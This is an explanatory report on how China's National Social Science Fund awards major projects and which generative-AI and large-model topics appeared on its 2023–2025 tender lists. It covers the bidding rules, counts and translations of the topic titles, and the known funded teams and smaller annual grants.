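# Major projects on generative AI and large models in China's National Social Science Fund, 2023–2024

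## How the fund awards its major projects

The National Social Science Fund of China (NSSFC) is the country's main state funder of research in the social sciences and humanities. Its highest grant class is the major project, usually worth 600,000–800,000 yuan. Teams bid on topics that the fund lists in advance, so each list shows which questions a Party-led body wanted scholars to study. In the year and a half after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the fund published two lists, one with 317 topics in October 2023 and one with 375 in April 2024. Four titles on the second list name generative AI or large models, compared with none on the first.

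Generative AI is software that learns patterns from many existing examples and produces new text, images, sound, video or code. A large model (大模型) is a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values, often billions, trained on data broad enough that developers can adapt it to many tasks. The best-known example is the language model behind ChatGPT. A deepfake is an image, recording or video that AI has made or altered so that a real person appears to say or do something they never did.

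### Party direction, state money

The National Office for Philosophy and Social Sciences (全国哲学社会科学工作办公室) runs the fund from day to day. It belongs to the Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department, which is in charge of propaganda, and is the working office of a National Leading Group that the Party's Central Committee set up in 2018. The provincial offices that handle applications are likewise part of the propaganda departments of provincial Party committees.

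Under the leading group's management rules for the fund, the *国家社会科学基金管理办法* (2013), all of the fund's money comes from the central government budget. The rules, which date from the time of the present group's predecessor, reserve the main decisions for the group, a Party body. It sets the funding priorities, approves the plan of topics and has the final say on every grant. Scholars advise on the topics and review the bids.

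### From a proposal to a tender list

The management rules require the fund to consult widely on its topics and to have experts examine them. Review groups, which are standing panels of senior scholars in each discipline, suggest topics for the plan. The National Office then publishes the resulting topics as a numbered tender list, and the review groups later judge the applications.

The length of this process matters for interpreting the lists, because if proposals for the 2023 round closed early that year, the list could hardly include much on ChatGPT. Neither tender announcement gives the dates when proposals were collected, so the evidence on timing is indirect, and it is conflicting.

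Some evidence suggests that the fund collects topics well in advance. Education and art have their own branches of the fund, which invite topics by open call. *关于征集国家社会科学基金教育学2023年度重大、重点课题选题的通知* is the call for 2023 education topics. The Ministry of Culture and Tourism issued its call for 2022 art topics on 26 October 2021, more than two months before the year began. If the main 2023 list followed the same calendar, its proposals would have come in around the time of ChatGPT's release, too early for most scholars to propose topics about it.

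But the National Office could also add a topic, or at least reword one, in under two weeks when the politics called for it. The third topic in its *2023年度国家社会科学基金重大项目招标选题* (2023), the 2023 tender list, concerns "Xi Jinping Thought on Culture". The Party introduced that phrase at a national conference on 7–8 October 2023, and the list came out on 20 October.

A subject may therefore be missing from the 2023 list because nobody proposed it in time or because the office passed it over. The dates do not show which, but the office did have the opportunity to add generative AI late, since the list appeared almost eleven months after ChatGPT's release and two months after China's Interim Measures on generative AI services took effect.

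### Bids, review and award

The formal bidder is an institution: a university, a Party school, an academy of social sciences, a military college or a research unit of a central ministry. The National Office's 2023 tender announcement, *2023年度国家社会科学基金重大项目招标公告*, requires each team to have exactly one chief expert, who leads the project and is responsible for it. This person must be a full professor or the equivalent, or hold an official post at bureau level or above. Nobody who leads an unfinished NSSFC grant may apply as chief expert. In each round, a chief expert may enter only one bid and may not join another team.

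Most projects have at most five subprojects, each led by a scholar of associate-professor rank or higher. These leaders usually come from several institutions, as in a 2024 award to Lanzhou University for research on government and "new quality productive forces", the Party's phrase for growth led by technology. *A Major Project of Prof. WANG Xuejun Approved by NSSFC* (Mu and Ma 2024) lists five subproject leaders besides the chief expert: two from Lanzhou and one each from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the Chinese Public Administration Society.

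Teams must choose a topic from the office's list. In 2023 they could adjust a topic's wording slightly, but could not narrow or change its content. A team that wanted to study generative AI that year had to do so under a listed topic with a different title. Bidders also had to submit three earlier publications in the topic's field. Because large models were so new, this requirement probably favoured researchers with a record in neighbouring areas such as data or algorithms.

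A bid then passes through several hands. The bidding institution and the chief expert have to guard both its "political direction" and its academic quality. The provincial office, or one of a few designated bodies in Beijing, then checks whether the bid and the team are eligible and forwards the bids that pass. The National Office checks eligibility again and sends the bid to experts. The tender announcements say little more than that about the review, but the 2013 management rules set out the procedure for the fund's grants in general:

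1. Specialists assess the application by correspondence.
2. A panel of the discipline's review group meets and votes. Its criteria are political direction, academic originality, practical value and feasibility, along with the applicant's record and budget.
3. The National Office rechecks the result and posts the proposed winners, normally for seven days, during which anyone may object under their own name.
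4. The leading group makes the final decision.

The National Office checks progress two years after the award. Projects that are going well, have published a lot and still have a large funding shortfall may then compete for more money. The check fell due from the end of December 2025 for the 2023 winners and falls due from 12 December 2026 for the 2024 winners.

The grants are small for teams of this size. The Finance Ministry's spending rules, *国家社会科学基金项目资金管理办法*, allow up to 40 per cent of the first 500,000 yuan of an ordinary budgeted grant, and 30 per cent of the next part, to go to overheads and staff bonuses. On a grant of 800,000 yuan, that is up to 290,000 yuan, which leaves as little as 510,000 for the research itself, or roughly 100,000 a year over five years. The National Office also holds back part of the grant until it has accepted the final results.

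Outside experts appraise the final work, usually without knowing who produced it, and the team may publish it only after the National Office has approved it. The team can publish interim papers sooner, but needs permission first for any that touch on state secrets or "important sensitive issues". The office cancels a project if its results have serious political problems. Publications must acknowledge the fund, which makes the grants easier to trace.

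### What changed between the two rounds

| | 2023 round | 2024 round |
|---|---|---|
| Tender announcement | 20 October 2023 | 12 April 2024 |
| Topics | 317 | 375 |
| Winners per topic | One in principle | One in principle, except on directional topics |
| Size of grant | Usually 600,000–800,000 yuan | 600,000–800,000 yuan |
| Online bidding opened | 5 November 2023 | 27 June 2024 |
| Expected duration | About five years | Three to five years |
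| Stated balance of research | Mainly basic | None stated |
| Awards announced | 28 December 2023 | 12 December 2024 |

The 2023 round moved quickly. Bidders had a month from the announcement until the online system closed on 20 November to submit a document of up to 50,000 characters. Provincial offices had three more days to forward the bids, and the winners were announced five weeks later, on the date given in Nankai University's *Seven NKU Projects are Approved as Major Projects* (2024). The 2024 round took eight months. Its opening date of 12 April comes from the web address of the National Office's original notice, linked in a circular by Hong Kong Baptist University (HKBU, 2024), and the award date comes from Mu and Ma.

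The larger change was in how closely bidders had to follow the listed topics. In its 2024 announcement, the National Office (2024) divided the topics into specific ones and directional ones, and marked the directional ones with an asterisk. Specific topics worked much as before, but with a firmer rule that bidders should in principle keep the wording unchanged. A directional topic is a broad heading under which each team writes its own title, and it is exempt from the rule of one winner per topic. For instance, the National Office's *2024年国家社会科学基金重大项目招标选题* (2024), the 2024 tender list, marks "the development of Marxist theory in developed countries" with an asterisk, so several teams could win under it with quite different projects. A count of titles on the 2024 list can therefore miss research proposed under a directional topic, and the record of winners is the better guide to that research.

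Both announcements open with political guidance, much of it shared. They take Xi Jinping Thought as their guide, invoke the Party's 20th Congress of 2022 and call for a Chinese "knowledge system" that does not depend on foreign theory. The 2024 text adds Xi Jinping Thought on Culture and a demand for the correct "political direction, value orientation and academic orientation". It is also more specific about the purpose of the research. In 2023 the office wanted research to serve the general work of Party and state. In 2024 it named two main targets: major theoretical or practical questions that bear on the Party's own theory and on "Chinese-style modernisation", and basic theoretical questions on which an independent Chinese social science depends.

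The 2023 announcement covered basic, applied and interdisciplinary research "with basic theoretical research as the mainstay". The 2024 announcement omits that phrase and specifies no other balance among the three. It adds "applied innovation" to the earlier aims of new knowledge, theory and methods, and refers to the "strategic needs" of Party and state. These changes look like a modest shift towards applied work, which would suit topics on the governance of a new technology. They are weak evidence of a change in policy, however, because such announcements consist largely of set phrases and basic theory remained one of the two main targets.

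The rules loosened further in the next round, which opened on 26 May 2025 with 315 topics. The National Office's *2025年国家社会科学基金重大项目招标公告* (2025) allowed one or two winners even on a specific topic.

### Grants with similar names

Most NSSFC grants are not major projects. The fund also awards smaller annual projects, which scholars with a doctorate can apply for without a professorship. The top class of annual project is the key project (重点项目), a name easily confused with major project (重大项目). According to the National Office's call for applications, *2024年国家社会科学基金年度项目申报公告* (2024), a key project was worth 350,000 yuan in 2024 and a general, youth or western project 200,000. Western projects are for institutions in China's western regions.

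The two kinds of grant also differ in who chooses the subject. In April 2023 the National Office issued a guide to annual-project topics, *国家社会科学基金项目2023年度课题指南* (2023), arranged by discipline. In 2024 it dropped the guide and asked applicants to write their own titles, offering only a list of encouraged themes that included the "digital and intelligent society". The subject of a 2024 annual project on generative AI is therefore one that a scholar chose and a panel was willing to fund, whereas a specific topic on the major-project list is one the National Office itself asked for. Anyone who applied for an annual project in 2024 could not lead a bid for a major one.

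Two other tenders of 2024 fall outside the 375 topics. In August the National Office invited bids on 121 topics about the Third Plenum, the Central Committee meeting of July 2024 that set out a programme of economic and institutional reform. Its *研究阐释党的二十届三中全会精神国家社会科学基金重大专项招标公告* (2024) offers grants of the same size for these "major special" projects. The education branch ran its own tender, and its *2024年度国家社科基金教育学重大项目招标公告* (2024) lists 14 topics at 600,000 yuan each. Research on AI in schools could win a major grant through the education tender without appearing on the main list.

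Technical research on AI is mostly funded by a different body, the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which comes under the Ministry of Science and Technology. For its own "major projects" in 2023, the foundation's information-science department set a usual ceiling of 18 million yuan each in direct costs, according to its call for proposals, *关于征集2023年度信息科学领域重大项目立项建议的通知*. This is more than twenty times the top NSSFC grant of 800,000 yuan. If all 317 topics in the 2023 social science round had been funded at that top amount, the round would have cost about 254 million yuan, roughly as much as fourteen of the foundation's projects at their ceiling. An NSSFC major project grant can pay for legal analysis, surveys, conferences and research assistants, but hardly for training a large model.

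## What the 2023 and 2024 tender lists asked for

A tender list consists of numbered titles, without summaries or explanations. The Chinese term for artificial intelligence, 人工智能, appears in 7 of the 317 titles on the 2023 list and 14 of the 375 on the 2024 list. Generative AI (生成式人工智能) appears in two of the 2024 titles, and large models appear in two others.

### The count

A title counts once if the characters 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") appear anywhere in it. This includes some titles where AI is only a research tool, such as no. 257 in 2024, on how the ability to use language declines with age. It excludes titles on closely related subjects, such as no. 186 in the same year, on algorithms. A looser rule counts any title containing 智能 ("intelligence" or "intelligent"), the second half of that term. The table applies both rules to four years of lists, starting with the fund's 2022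 list, *2022年度国家社会科学基金重大项目招标选题*.

| List | Titles | Containing 人工智能 | Share of list | Containing 智能 in any form | Naming generative AI | Naming large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 343 | 4 | 1.2% | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 317 | 7 | 2.2% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 375 | 14 | 3.7% | 19 | 2 | 2 |
| 2025 | 315 | 14 | 4.4% | 15 | 2 | 0 |

Between 2023 and 2024, the number of AI titles doubled under the strict rule and nearly doubled under the loose one. The 2024 list is longer, but that explains little of the increase, since at the 2023 rate its 375 titles would have included about eight on AI. AI titles were already becoming more common between 2022 and 2023, before any mentioned generative AI, so ChatGPT cannot explain the whole trend. The numbers are also so small that a few decisions in the National Office could have produced most of the change.

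Titles are also a poor guide to the research itself. Two teams bidding on the same topic may plan different studies, and a topic may attract no bid good enough to win. The lists show only what the office was willing to advertise, not what scholars proposed or what the fund paid for.

### 2023: AI in general

These are the seven AI titles of 2023. All of them end in 研究 ("research"), which the translations leave out.

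| No. | Title | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 人工智能背景下的劳动价值论研究 | The labour theory of value against the background of AI |
| 71 | 人工智能对制造业转型升级的影响与治理体系研究 | The effect of AI on the transformation and upgrading of manufacturing, and a governance system for it |
| 105 | 人脑智能和新一代人工智能协同推动管理创新研究 | Human intelligence and new-generation AI jointly driving innovation in management |
| 177 | 人工智能技术背景下算法传播的中国本土理论体系建构研究 | Building a native Chinese theory of algorithmic communication against the background of AI |
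| 185 | 人工智能颠覆性应用的社会影响与信息治理研究 | The social impact and information governance of disruptive applications of AI |
| 313 | 人工智能发展对全球重点国家国力变化的综合影响研究 | The combined effect of AI development on changes in the national power of key countries |
| 314 | 人工智能时代大国跨境数据战略竞争与中国应对研究 | Strategic competition among major powers over cross-border data in the age of AI, and China's response |

No. 185 was the obvious choice for a team that wanted to study ChatGPT. Its title did not limit which applications a team could study, and by October 2023 ChatGPT was the most prominent "disruptive application" of AI. But "disruptive" (颠覆性) does not refer only to generative AI. No. 312 on the same list is about "disruptive technology" and international relations, and is not confined to AI.

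In 2022 the office had listed a similar topic, "the social impact and governance system of commercial applications of AI" (no. 121). The 2023 title replaces "commercial" with "disruptive" and "governance system" with "information governance". The 2022 topic was listed among economic ones, next to the platform economy and supply chains, while the 2023 topic is among those of information management, the discipline that grew out of library science and the study of intelligence gathering. Wuhan University's *Our University Approved for 9 National Social Science Fund Major Bidding Projects* credits its School of Information Management with the awards for two neighbouring topics, on competition over technological security (no. 184) and the history of Chinese bibliography (no. 183). "Information governance" can mean controlling harmful or false information, or managing information well so that people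 can find and trust it.

Most of the other titles concern older questions that AI raises in a new form. Marx's labour theory of value holds that human labour is the source of the value of goods, while machines only pass on the value already in them. No. 70 is a topic in basic Marxist theory because a machine that does mental work makes that distinction harder to maintain. No. 71 concerns industrial policy, with a clause on governance. No. 105 belongs to management studies, and Chinese policy documents have used its phrase "new-generation AI" since 2017, well before chatbots like ChatGPT.

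No. 177 concerns algorithmic communication, in which software decides which news or videos each user sees. The office wanted a "native Chinese" theory of it, in line with the general call for scholarship that does not depend on foreign theory. Such recommendation systems select existing content and need not generate any. The 2023 title closest to generated content is no. 176, which is outside the seven and concerns the challenge that "intelligent media" pose to the truthfulness of news. A study of news stories invented by a language model would fit under that title.

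Nos. 313 and 314 treat AI as a factor in rivalry between states. The 2024 list repeats no. 313 word for word as no. 307. At least six other titles appear on both lists, including one on the history of the Ryukyu Kingdom and one on guild halls along the middle Yangtze, so the repetition was not special to AI. The office gives no reasons for relisting topics. It may have found no winner for them the first time, or it may have remained interested in them.

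### 2024: generative AI and large models by name

The table below leaves out four of the fourteen AI titles from 2024 because AI is mainly a tool or a setting in them. They concern the use of AI to identify promising future industries (no. 84), the control of financial risk (no. 103), language and ageing (no. 257) and computational archival science (no. 375). The table also includes no. 186, on algorithms, which is not one of the fourteen but is close in subject.

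| No. | Title | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | 人工智能技术变革对我国经济社会发展的影响及对策研究 | The effect of technological change in AI on China's economic and social development, and responses |
| 64 | 人工智能大模型驱动的科技创新与产业升级策略研究 | Strategies for technological innovation and industrial upgrading driven by large AI models |
| 134 | 人工智能“深度伪造”对刑事司法的挑战及应对研究 | The challenge of AI "deepfakes" to criminal justice, and responses |
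| 139 | 新一代生成式人工智能发展的法治问题研究 | Rule-of-law issues in the development of new-generation generative AI |
| 183 | 人工智能大模型的统计理论方法与应用研究 | Statistical theory, methods and applications of large AI models |
| 184* | 大数据、互联网和人工智能发展的社会影响与风险治理研究 | The social impact and risk governance of the development of big data, the internet and AI |
| 185 | 生成式人工智能传播风险及综合治理研究 | The communication risks of generative AI and their comprehensive governance |
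| 186 | 智能化时代算法应用的社会影响及其治理研究 | The social impact of applied algorithms in the intelligent age, and its governance |
| 216 | 人工智能生产内容对舆论生态的挑战、影响与治理研究 | The challenges and effects of AI-produced content for the public-opinion environment, and its governance |
| 307 | 人工智能发展对全球重点国家国力变化的综合影响研究 | The combined effect of AI development on changes in the national power of key countries |
| 315 | 人工智能国际治理趋势及对策研究 | Trends in the international governance of AI, and responses |

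No. 139 is the broadest of the legal topics. The term 法治, usually translated as "rule of law", covers lawmaking, law enforcement and the work of the courts. A team could therefore write about liability for false output, the use of personal data in training, copyright or the case for new legislation. The title does not indicate which of these mattered most to the office.

No. 134 concerns deepfakes, a narrow use of the technology. Its term "criminal justice" is broad enough to cover both crimes committed with deepfakes, such as a fraudster imitating a relative's voice on the telephone, and fake evidence that corrupts a trial. Courts that accept recordings as proof must now ask whether a machine made them.

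The communication titles overlap considerably. No. 185 concerns the risks that arise as generative AI produces and spreads information. It uses the phrase "comprehensive governance" (综合治理), a standard Chinese administrative term for several authorities tackling a problem together by legal, technical and social means. No. 216 also concerns generative AI, since its subject is AI-produced content, but it does not use the word "generative". The office's concern here is the "public-opinion environment" (舆论生态), the setting in which opinions form and circulate. The list places this topic shortly before no. 220, which is about false information about China in an "international opinion war".

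The office returned to the "social impact and governance" formula of the two previous years in nos. 184 and 186, one of which is broader than the other. No. 184 is the only directional topic among the AI titles, and the topic on the 2024 list under which generative AI research could most easily have been funded without being counted. Two other directional topics leave similar room for this: no. 177, on governing the state in a "digital and intelligent age", and no. 369, on how digital and intelligent technology changes research in the humanities and social sciences.

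Among the large-model titles, by contrast, No. 64 presents the models as an engine of growth and is listed with topics on industrial policy, while No. 183 falls under statistics, one of the 23 disciplines the fund covered in 2023. Researchers working on No. 183 might study how reliably a model's performance on one set of data carries over to another, or how to measure the uncertainty of its answers. Such work could help regulators, though the title does not mention regulation.

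No. 315 extends the subject to the AI rules that other states and international bodies were developing. The word before "research" in its title is 对策 ("responses" or "countermeasures"), so the office wanted advice for China as well as a description of the trend.

### Which risks appear, and which do not

None of the seven AI titles in 2023 contains the word for risk (风险) or challenge (挑战), but five of the fourteen in 2024 contain at least one of them. Four of those five (nos. 134, 184, 185 and 216) are about hazards of the technology itself, and the fifth, no. 103, is about financial risks that AI might help to control. The 2023 titles used milder words, including "impact", "background" and, in no. 314, "competition".

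The specific hazards in the 2024 titles concern false or unwelcome information, public opinion or crime, and the office paired each with a legal or administrative remedy. The fund is run from the Party's Publicity Department, which may explain this focus. An equally plausible explanation is the state of the technology in early 2024, when people could already see harm from deepfakes and machine-written news.

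The choice between the two new terms also follows a pattern. Both titles with "generative AI" concern law or risk, while both with "large models" concern industry or method. The terms describe largely the same systems, since a chatbot is generative AI by what it does and a large model by how it is built. Regulators use "generative AI" in the Interim Measures, which may explain why the office used it for governance topics. Four titles are too few to prove that the office chose the terms this way deliberately, but a search for "large models" alone would miss both governance topics, and a search for "generative AI" alone would miss the industrial one.

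No title on either list mentions an AI law, although the office does name statutes when it wants research on them. The 2024 list, for example, has topics on the new Company Law (no. 93) and the Civil Code (no. 129). A team working on a draft AI law could still have applied under no. 139.

No title mentions alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals or values its makers intend, or the possibility that people might lose control of a very capable system. The word 安全, which means both "safety" and "security", is missing from all fourteen AI titles of 2024, although it is common in the list's topics on food supply, energy, finance and the state. A team that wanted to cover loss of control could have included it under no. 184 or no. 315, but the wording shows that the office had not made it a separate subject, at a time when researchers abroad and some in China were discussing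 it openly.

### What the topics were worth

The 2024 tender announcement set grants at 600,000 to 800,000 yuan each. Funding one project for each of the four titles that name generative AI or large models would cost 2.4–3.2 million yuan, just over one per cent of the 225–300 million yuan needed to fund one project for every topic on the list.

A broader definition adds the five titles closest to them, nos. 134, 184, 186, 216 and 315. Nine grants would total 5.4–7.2 million yuan. Grants for all fourteen titles containing 人工智能 would total 8.4–11.2 million, compared with 4.2–5.6 million for the seven in 2023. These are the sums on offer, and the amount awarded could be lower if some topics have no winner, or higher if no. 184, a directional topic, produces several grants.

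The office offered more in its special tender on the Third Plenum that August. The only topic to mention AI is no. 96, on "the laws of development and management mechanisms of generative AI", with "laws" (规律) meaning regularities, not statutes. At the usual rate, with one or two winners, the topic was worth 600,000 to 1.6 million yuan in total. The office expected results in two to three years, sooner than from an ordinary major project. The two topics just before it concern the reform of internet management and the joint management of news propaganda and online opinion, so the office again listed generative AI alongside topics on controlling information.

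### The lists after 2024

Fourteen of the 315 titles in the 2025 list contain 人工智能 (artificial intelligence). The share is higher than in 2024 under the strict rule and slightly lower under the loose one, so the growth of 2024 had more or less levelled off. The titles no longer mention large models, but generative AI still appears, in two new topics.

No. 25, "the value alignment of generative AI" (生成式人工智能的价值观对齐), is the first topic in these lists to mention alignment. It is listed among philosophical topics, after one on the ethics of intellectual property and one on the aesthetics of AI-produced content. The title does not specify whose values are meant. A philosopher might read it as a question about human values in general and how a machine could learn them, while a reader of Chinese regulation might think first of the "core socialist values" that the Interim Measures require generated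 content to uphold. On either reading, the topic is what values a model should express. This is only part of what AI safety researchers mean by alignment, and it does not necessarily cover the problem of systems that resist correction.

No. 225 covers the "content safety" risks of generative AI and the system for regulating them. The topic just before it is on what big-data algorithms mean for "political security", which in official Chinese usage refers chiefly to the security of Party rule. The 2024 topics on deepfakes and international governance are repeated unchanged as nos. 254 and 163. Other topics are more practical than before, covering copyright in work made with AI (no. 257), the labour market (no. 161), tax policy to support the AI industry (no. 155) and the effect of AI-made content on the outlook of young people (no. 275). No. 226 is a comparison of how the main developed countries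 govern big data and AI, intended to provide a foreign model of regulation.

The topic closest to AI legislation came later, in a special tender on the Fourth Plenum, the Central Committee meeting of October 2025. Universities were circulating the list of 124 topics by that December, and no. 26 is "strengthening the legal system and ethical guidelines for AI governance". Its title uses 法制, a body of laws and institutions, where the 2024 topic on generative AI used the broader term 法治. It does not specify a single comprehensive AI law and could also cover a set of separate rules.

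No general list of major-project topics for 2026 appears to be public as of early December 2026. The subject seems to have become routine, judging by two related documents from the fund. The guide to research directions for its smaller annual projects, *2026年国家社会科学基金年度项目重点研究方向* (2026), includes "AI development and governance" and the ethics of science and technology among dozens of other themes. The arts branch's separate list of 22 major-project topics, *2026年国家社科基金艺术学重大项目招标选题* (2026), ends with one on ethical norms and "cultural security" for generative AI in the arts.

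## Who was funded

Universities publicised their own successes after the National Office announced the winners of each round, and journal articles list the numbers of the grants that funded them. These notices and articles identify the chief experts of three major projects on AI or a closely related subject, and give the project numbers of two more. They show which institutions and disciplines received funding, but not who else applied or why the reviewers chose the winning teams.

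### The major projects

| Round and topic | Subject | Chief expert | Institution | Discipline | Project number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, no. 185 | Disruptive applications of AI | Cha Xianjin | Wuhan University | Information management | Not identified |
| 2023, no. 67 | Future industries driven by "digital + algorithm" | Shi Zhanzhong | Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Industrial economics | Not identified |
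| 2023, nos. 70, 71, 105, 177, 313, 314 | The other six AI topics | Not identified | Not identified | Not identified | Not identified |
| 2024, no. 64 | Large models and industrial upgrading | Sun Xiaohua | Dalian University of Technology | Economics and management | Not identified |
| 2024, no. 139 | Rule-of-law issues of generative AI | Not identified | Not identified | Law | 24&ZD135 |
| 2024, title not on the list | Assessing social risk with digital methods | Not identified | Not identified | Not identified | 24&ZD168 |
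| 2024, nos. 134, 183, 185, 216, 315 | Deepfakes, large-model statistics, communication risks, AI-produced content, international governance | Not identified | Not identified | Not identified | Not identified |

The winners of the remaining 2024 topics on AI and algorithms, including the broad nos. 57 and 184, are also unidentified. Some of these topics may have had no winner.

Cha Xianjin, an information scientist at Wuhan University's School of Information Management, won the 2023 topic closest to ChatGPT, according to the university, which gives only the project's title. The same school won five of the nine topics numbered 183 to 191, which cover information science and neighbouring fields. One of the five is on intelligence support for a "resilient society", and another is a knowledge base of research methods in information science. Cha's award may therefore owe as much to the school's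 standing in its field as to any particular plan for studying generative AI. Wuhan University had won 55 major projects in five years, the second-highest total among Chinese universities.

Shi Zhanzhong's project is not counted among the AI titles because its title uses "digital + algorithm" rather than "AI". Shanghai Jiao Tong University does not describe the project's aims, but the project probably covers AI, since the university describes Shi as an industrial economist who has recently concentrated on AI and the digital economy. Shi has published more than 90 papers and led four NSSFC major projects. He has also served as an assistant district mayor in Shanghai, promoting cooperation between universities and industry.

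Only Sun Xiaohua's project comes with a statement of purpose. According to Dalian University of Technology's *Professor Sun Xiaohua's Team Won the Bid for Major Project* (2025), the team will propose strategies for upgrading traditional and emerging industries with large models, and will design governance mechanisms to speed up the formation of "new quality productive forces". The listed topic does not mention governance. In the plan, governance is a means to growth, and there is no mention of the harms addressed in the legal and communication topics. The notice does not list the subprojects.

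All three known chief experts work in economics, management or information science. This is weak evidence that those disciplines dominated, because the three account for only a small part of the AI topics and are at universities that happened to publicise them.

The legal topic was certainly funded, since journal articles acknowledge project 24&ZD135. The other numbered grant, 24&ZD168, has supported AI research although its title does not mention AI. The grant is for assessing and responding to social risk with digital and intelligent methods, "from the perspective of state governance". Two Nanjing University sociologists, Chen Zhuo and Chen Yunsong (2026), acknowledge it in *大模型时代* ("The era of large models"), a paper on the humanlike attributes of generative AI and their social effects.

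That title matches none of the 375 on the National Office's 2024 list, so the team probably wrote it under a directional topic, most likely no. 177, on governing the state in a digital and intelligent age. The project number slightly supports this. Award 135 went to topic no. 139, which suggests that the office numbered the awards roughly in list order, and award 168 would then fall near no. 177. However, the grant itself may have little to do with generative AI. Its title presents digital technology as a research method, and the paper also acknowledges a separate postdoctoral grant on using AI in social science.

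### Topics that came back

The topic on AI and national power, which the office listed in both years, may have found no winner in 2023.

Wuhan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Nankai University together announced 18 awards for 2023, and none of those topics was listed again in 2024. This is consistent with the office relisting only topics without a winner, but it does not settle the question. Only seven titles from the whole 2023 list return word for word, so even if relisting had nothing to do with awards, there would be about a two-in-three chance that 18 topics picked at random included none of the seven.

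The topics on deepfakes and international AI governance may also have had no winner in 2024, which would explain two of that year's gaps. Both returned unchanged in 2025, whereas nos. 64 and 139, which had winners, did not. The topics on large-model statistics and communication risks did not return either. But the office may instead have wanted a second team on the two topics it relisted. It also relisted many subjects unrelated to AI. Six of the first thirty titles on its 2025 list exactly repeat 2024 titles.

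### Annual projects on generative AI

The record is much fuller for the smaller annual projects. The library of Hebei Finance University used the fund's project database to list those with "generative AI" in their titles, and published the list in its bulletin *学科动态专题报道* (2025). It includes 9 projects for 2023 (1 key, 5 general and 3 youth) and 26 for 2024 (3 key, 12 general, 10 youth and 1 western).

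At the 2024 rates, the 26 grants were worth 5.65 million yuan, more than the office offered for one award on each of the four major topics that named generative AI or large models. The count of 26 is a minimum because it leaves out projects whose titles use "large model" or another term instead.

The nine grants of 2023 show that the fund had enough scholars willing to work on generative AI, although its list of major projects that year did not include the term.

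| Discipline | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 1 | 5 |
| Law | 2 | 4 |
| Marxism-Leninism and scientific socialism | 0 | 4 |
| Linguistics | 0 | 3 |
| Philosophy | 2 | 2 |
| Journalism and communication | 2 | 2 |
| Applied economics | 1 | 2 |
| Library and information science | 0 | 2 |
| Sociology | 1 | 1 |
| Political science | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 26 |

Eight of the nine projects in 2023 concern risk, ethics, legal liability or governance. At China University of Political Science and Law, Li Yuanli won a youth grant to study the criminal liability of companies that provide generative AI, and Zhang Linghan won the year's only key project, on the technology's legal status and regulation. Li Yang's project at Tsinghua University is on the ethics of responsibility, and Li Pengxiang's at Minzu University of China is on the protection of personal information. The exception is Jiao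 Zhilun's project at Nankai University, on how generative AI can help industries digitise.

In 2024 the subjects became more varied and more political. Seven of the 26 projects deal with ideology, political education, political security or online opinion, none of which appears in the 2023 titles. An Na at Beijing Jiaotong University is studying ideological risks online, and Liu Chen at the University of Shanghai for Science and Technology is studying the risk that generative AI will influence people's ideology by shaping how they think. Two other projects cover the technology's effects on the political education that Chinese universities require of their students. Zhejiang Police College won a grant in both years, for research on risky behaviour online in 2023 and on political security in 2024.

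The only western project, led by Deng Qiuping at the Sichuan Academy of Social Sciences, concerns ideological risks in public opinion about Tibet. The topic closely fits the aims of western projects. In its answers to applicants' questions, the National Office lists social stability, ethnic unity and "safeguarding the unification of the motherland" among those aims.

Applicants may have turned to ideology because they thought it important or because they expected panels to favour it. Without the rejected applications, it is impossible to tell how much of the pattern reflects applicants' choices rather than the panels'.

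But none of the seven is a key project. The three key grants of 2024 went to more practical subjects. Ren Wen at Beijing Foreign Studies University is comparing countries' translation capacity, Lin Zhaoying at Fuzhou University is studying how generative AI could make monetary policy more precise, and Yu Hao at Zhejiang University of Technology is studying digital platform companies and their regulation. Three smaller projects concern employment, including one by Ma Yefeng at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences on the demand for labour. The legal projects shifted from the general duties of AI companies to narrower disputes over ownership of AI-made content, the use of people's likenesses and criminal protection for copyright. Another legal project covers cyberterrorism.

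Zou Quanyi at South China University of Technology won a 2024 youth project grant on "value alignment" in the ethics of AI communication, a year before the National Office put the value alignment of generative AI on its major-project list. The grant falls under journalism and communication, so it probably concerns the values that generated content expresses. None of the 35 titles across the two years mentions the possibility of people losing control of AI systems.

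The 26 grants of 2024 went to 26 different institutions, including provincial academies, a police college and the military's National University of Defense Technology, but not Peking, Tsinghua or Wuhan universities. The annual projects thus spread research on the subject well beyond the universities that usually win major projects, and they also opened it to younger scholars.

The library searched CNKI, China's main database of academic papers, and found only 22 publications from the 35 projects. CNKI classifies eight under automation technology, five under news and media and four under ethics. These counts don't measure the quality of the papers, and the 2024 projects had barely begun when the bulletin appeared in January 2025.

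### Education, the arts and the Third Plenum

In the 2023 round, the fund's education branch paid for a major project (VGA230012) on how new-generation AI affects education. This branch gives bidders more direction than the main fund does. Its 2023 tender guide, *2023年度国家社科基金教育学重大项目招标指南*, lists what a team must study under each topic and says that bidders should not substantially cut this content. A team studying research organised by universities, for example, had to cover its meaning, structures and evaluation.

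The project's research plan is visible in an undated list of topics for joint work with schools, *重大课题组与区域合作研究课题清单*, which the project team posted on a Peking University website. It does not name the chief expert. Three topics come directly from the subprojects:

- The first is a theory of how AI changes teaching, assessment and the school environment, with attention to pupils' ages, particular subjects and the conditions in each school.
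- For the second, the team is designing teaching platforms that use generative AI and data analysis. Schools specify what they need and test the products.
- The third concerns risks in primary and secondary schools. The team has built tools for identifying ethical, privacy and data-security risks, and trains schools to use them. The schools then look for these risks in their daily work, devise remedies and study whether the remedies help.

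Schools or local authorities are to lead seven more topics, with theoretical and methodological support from the team. These range from science teaching to school management. One is whether counselling by generative AI might make pupils more dependent on the internet and so worsen depression. The team also warns that a reform cannot last if it lightens pupils' workload by adding to their teachers'. Of the projects with a known plan, only this one tests ways of reducing AI's risks where people use it.

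In the arts branch, the Ministry of Culture and Tourism's 2024 award list, *2024年度国家社科基金艺术学项目立项名单*, includes a key project by Mao Yachen of the Chinese National Academy of Arts on creating dance with large models and human–computer interaction (24AE013). Chen Xuguang of Peking University has another key project, on film theory in the age of AI (24AC008).

Only one topic in the special round on the Third Plenum was about generative AI, and its winner is unidentified. The National Office also invited bids on lawmaking in "key, emerging and foreign-related fields" (no. 77), and a team could have studied AI legislation under that topic.

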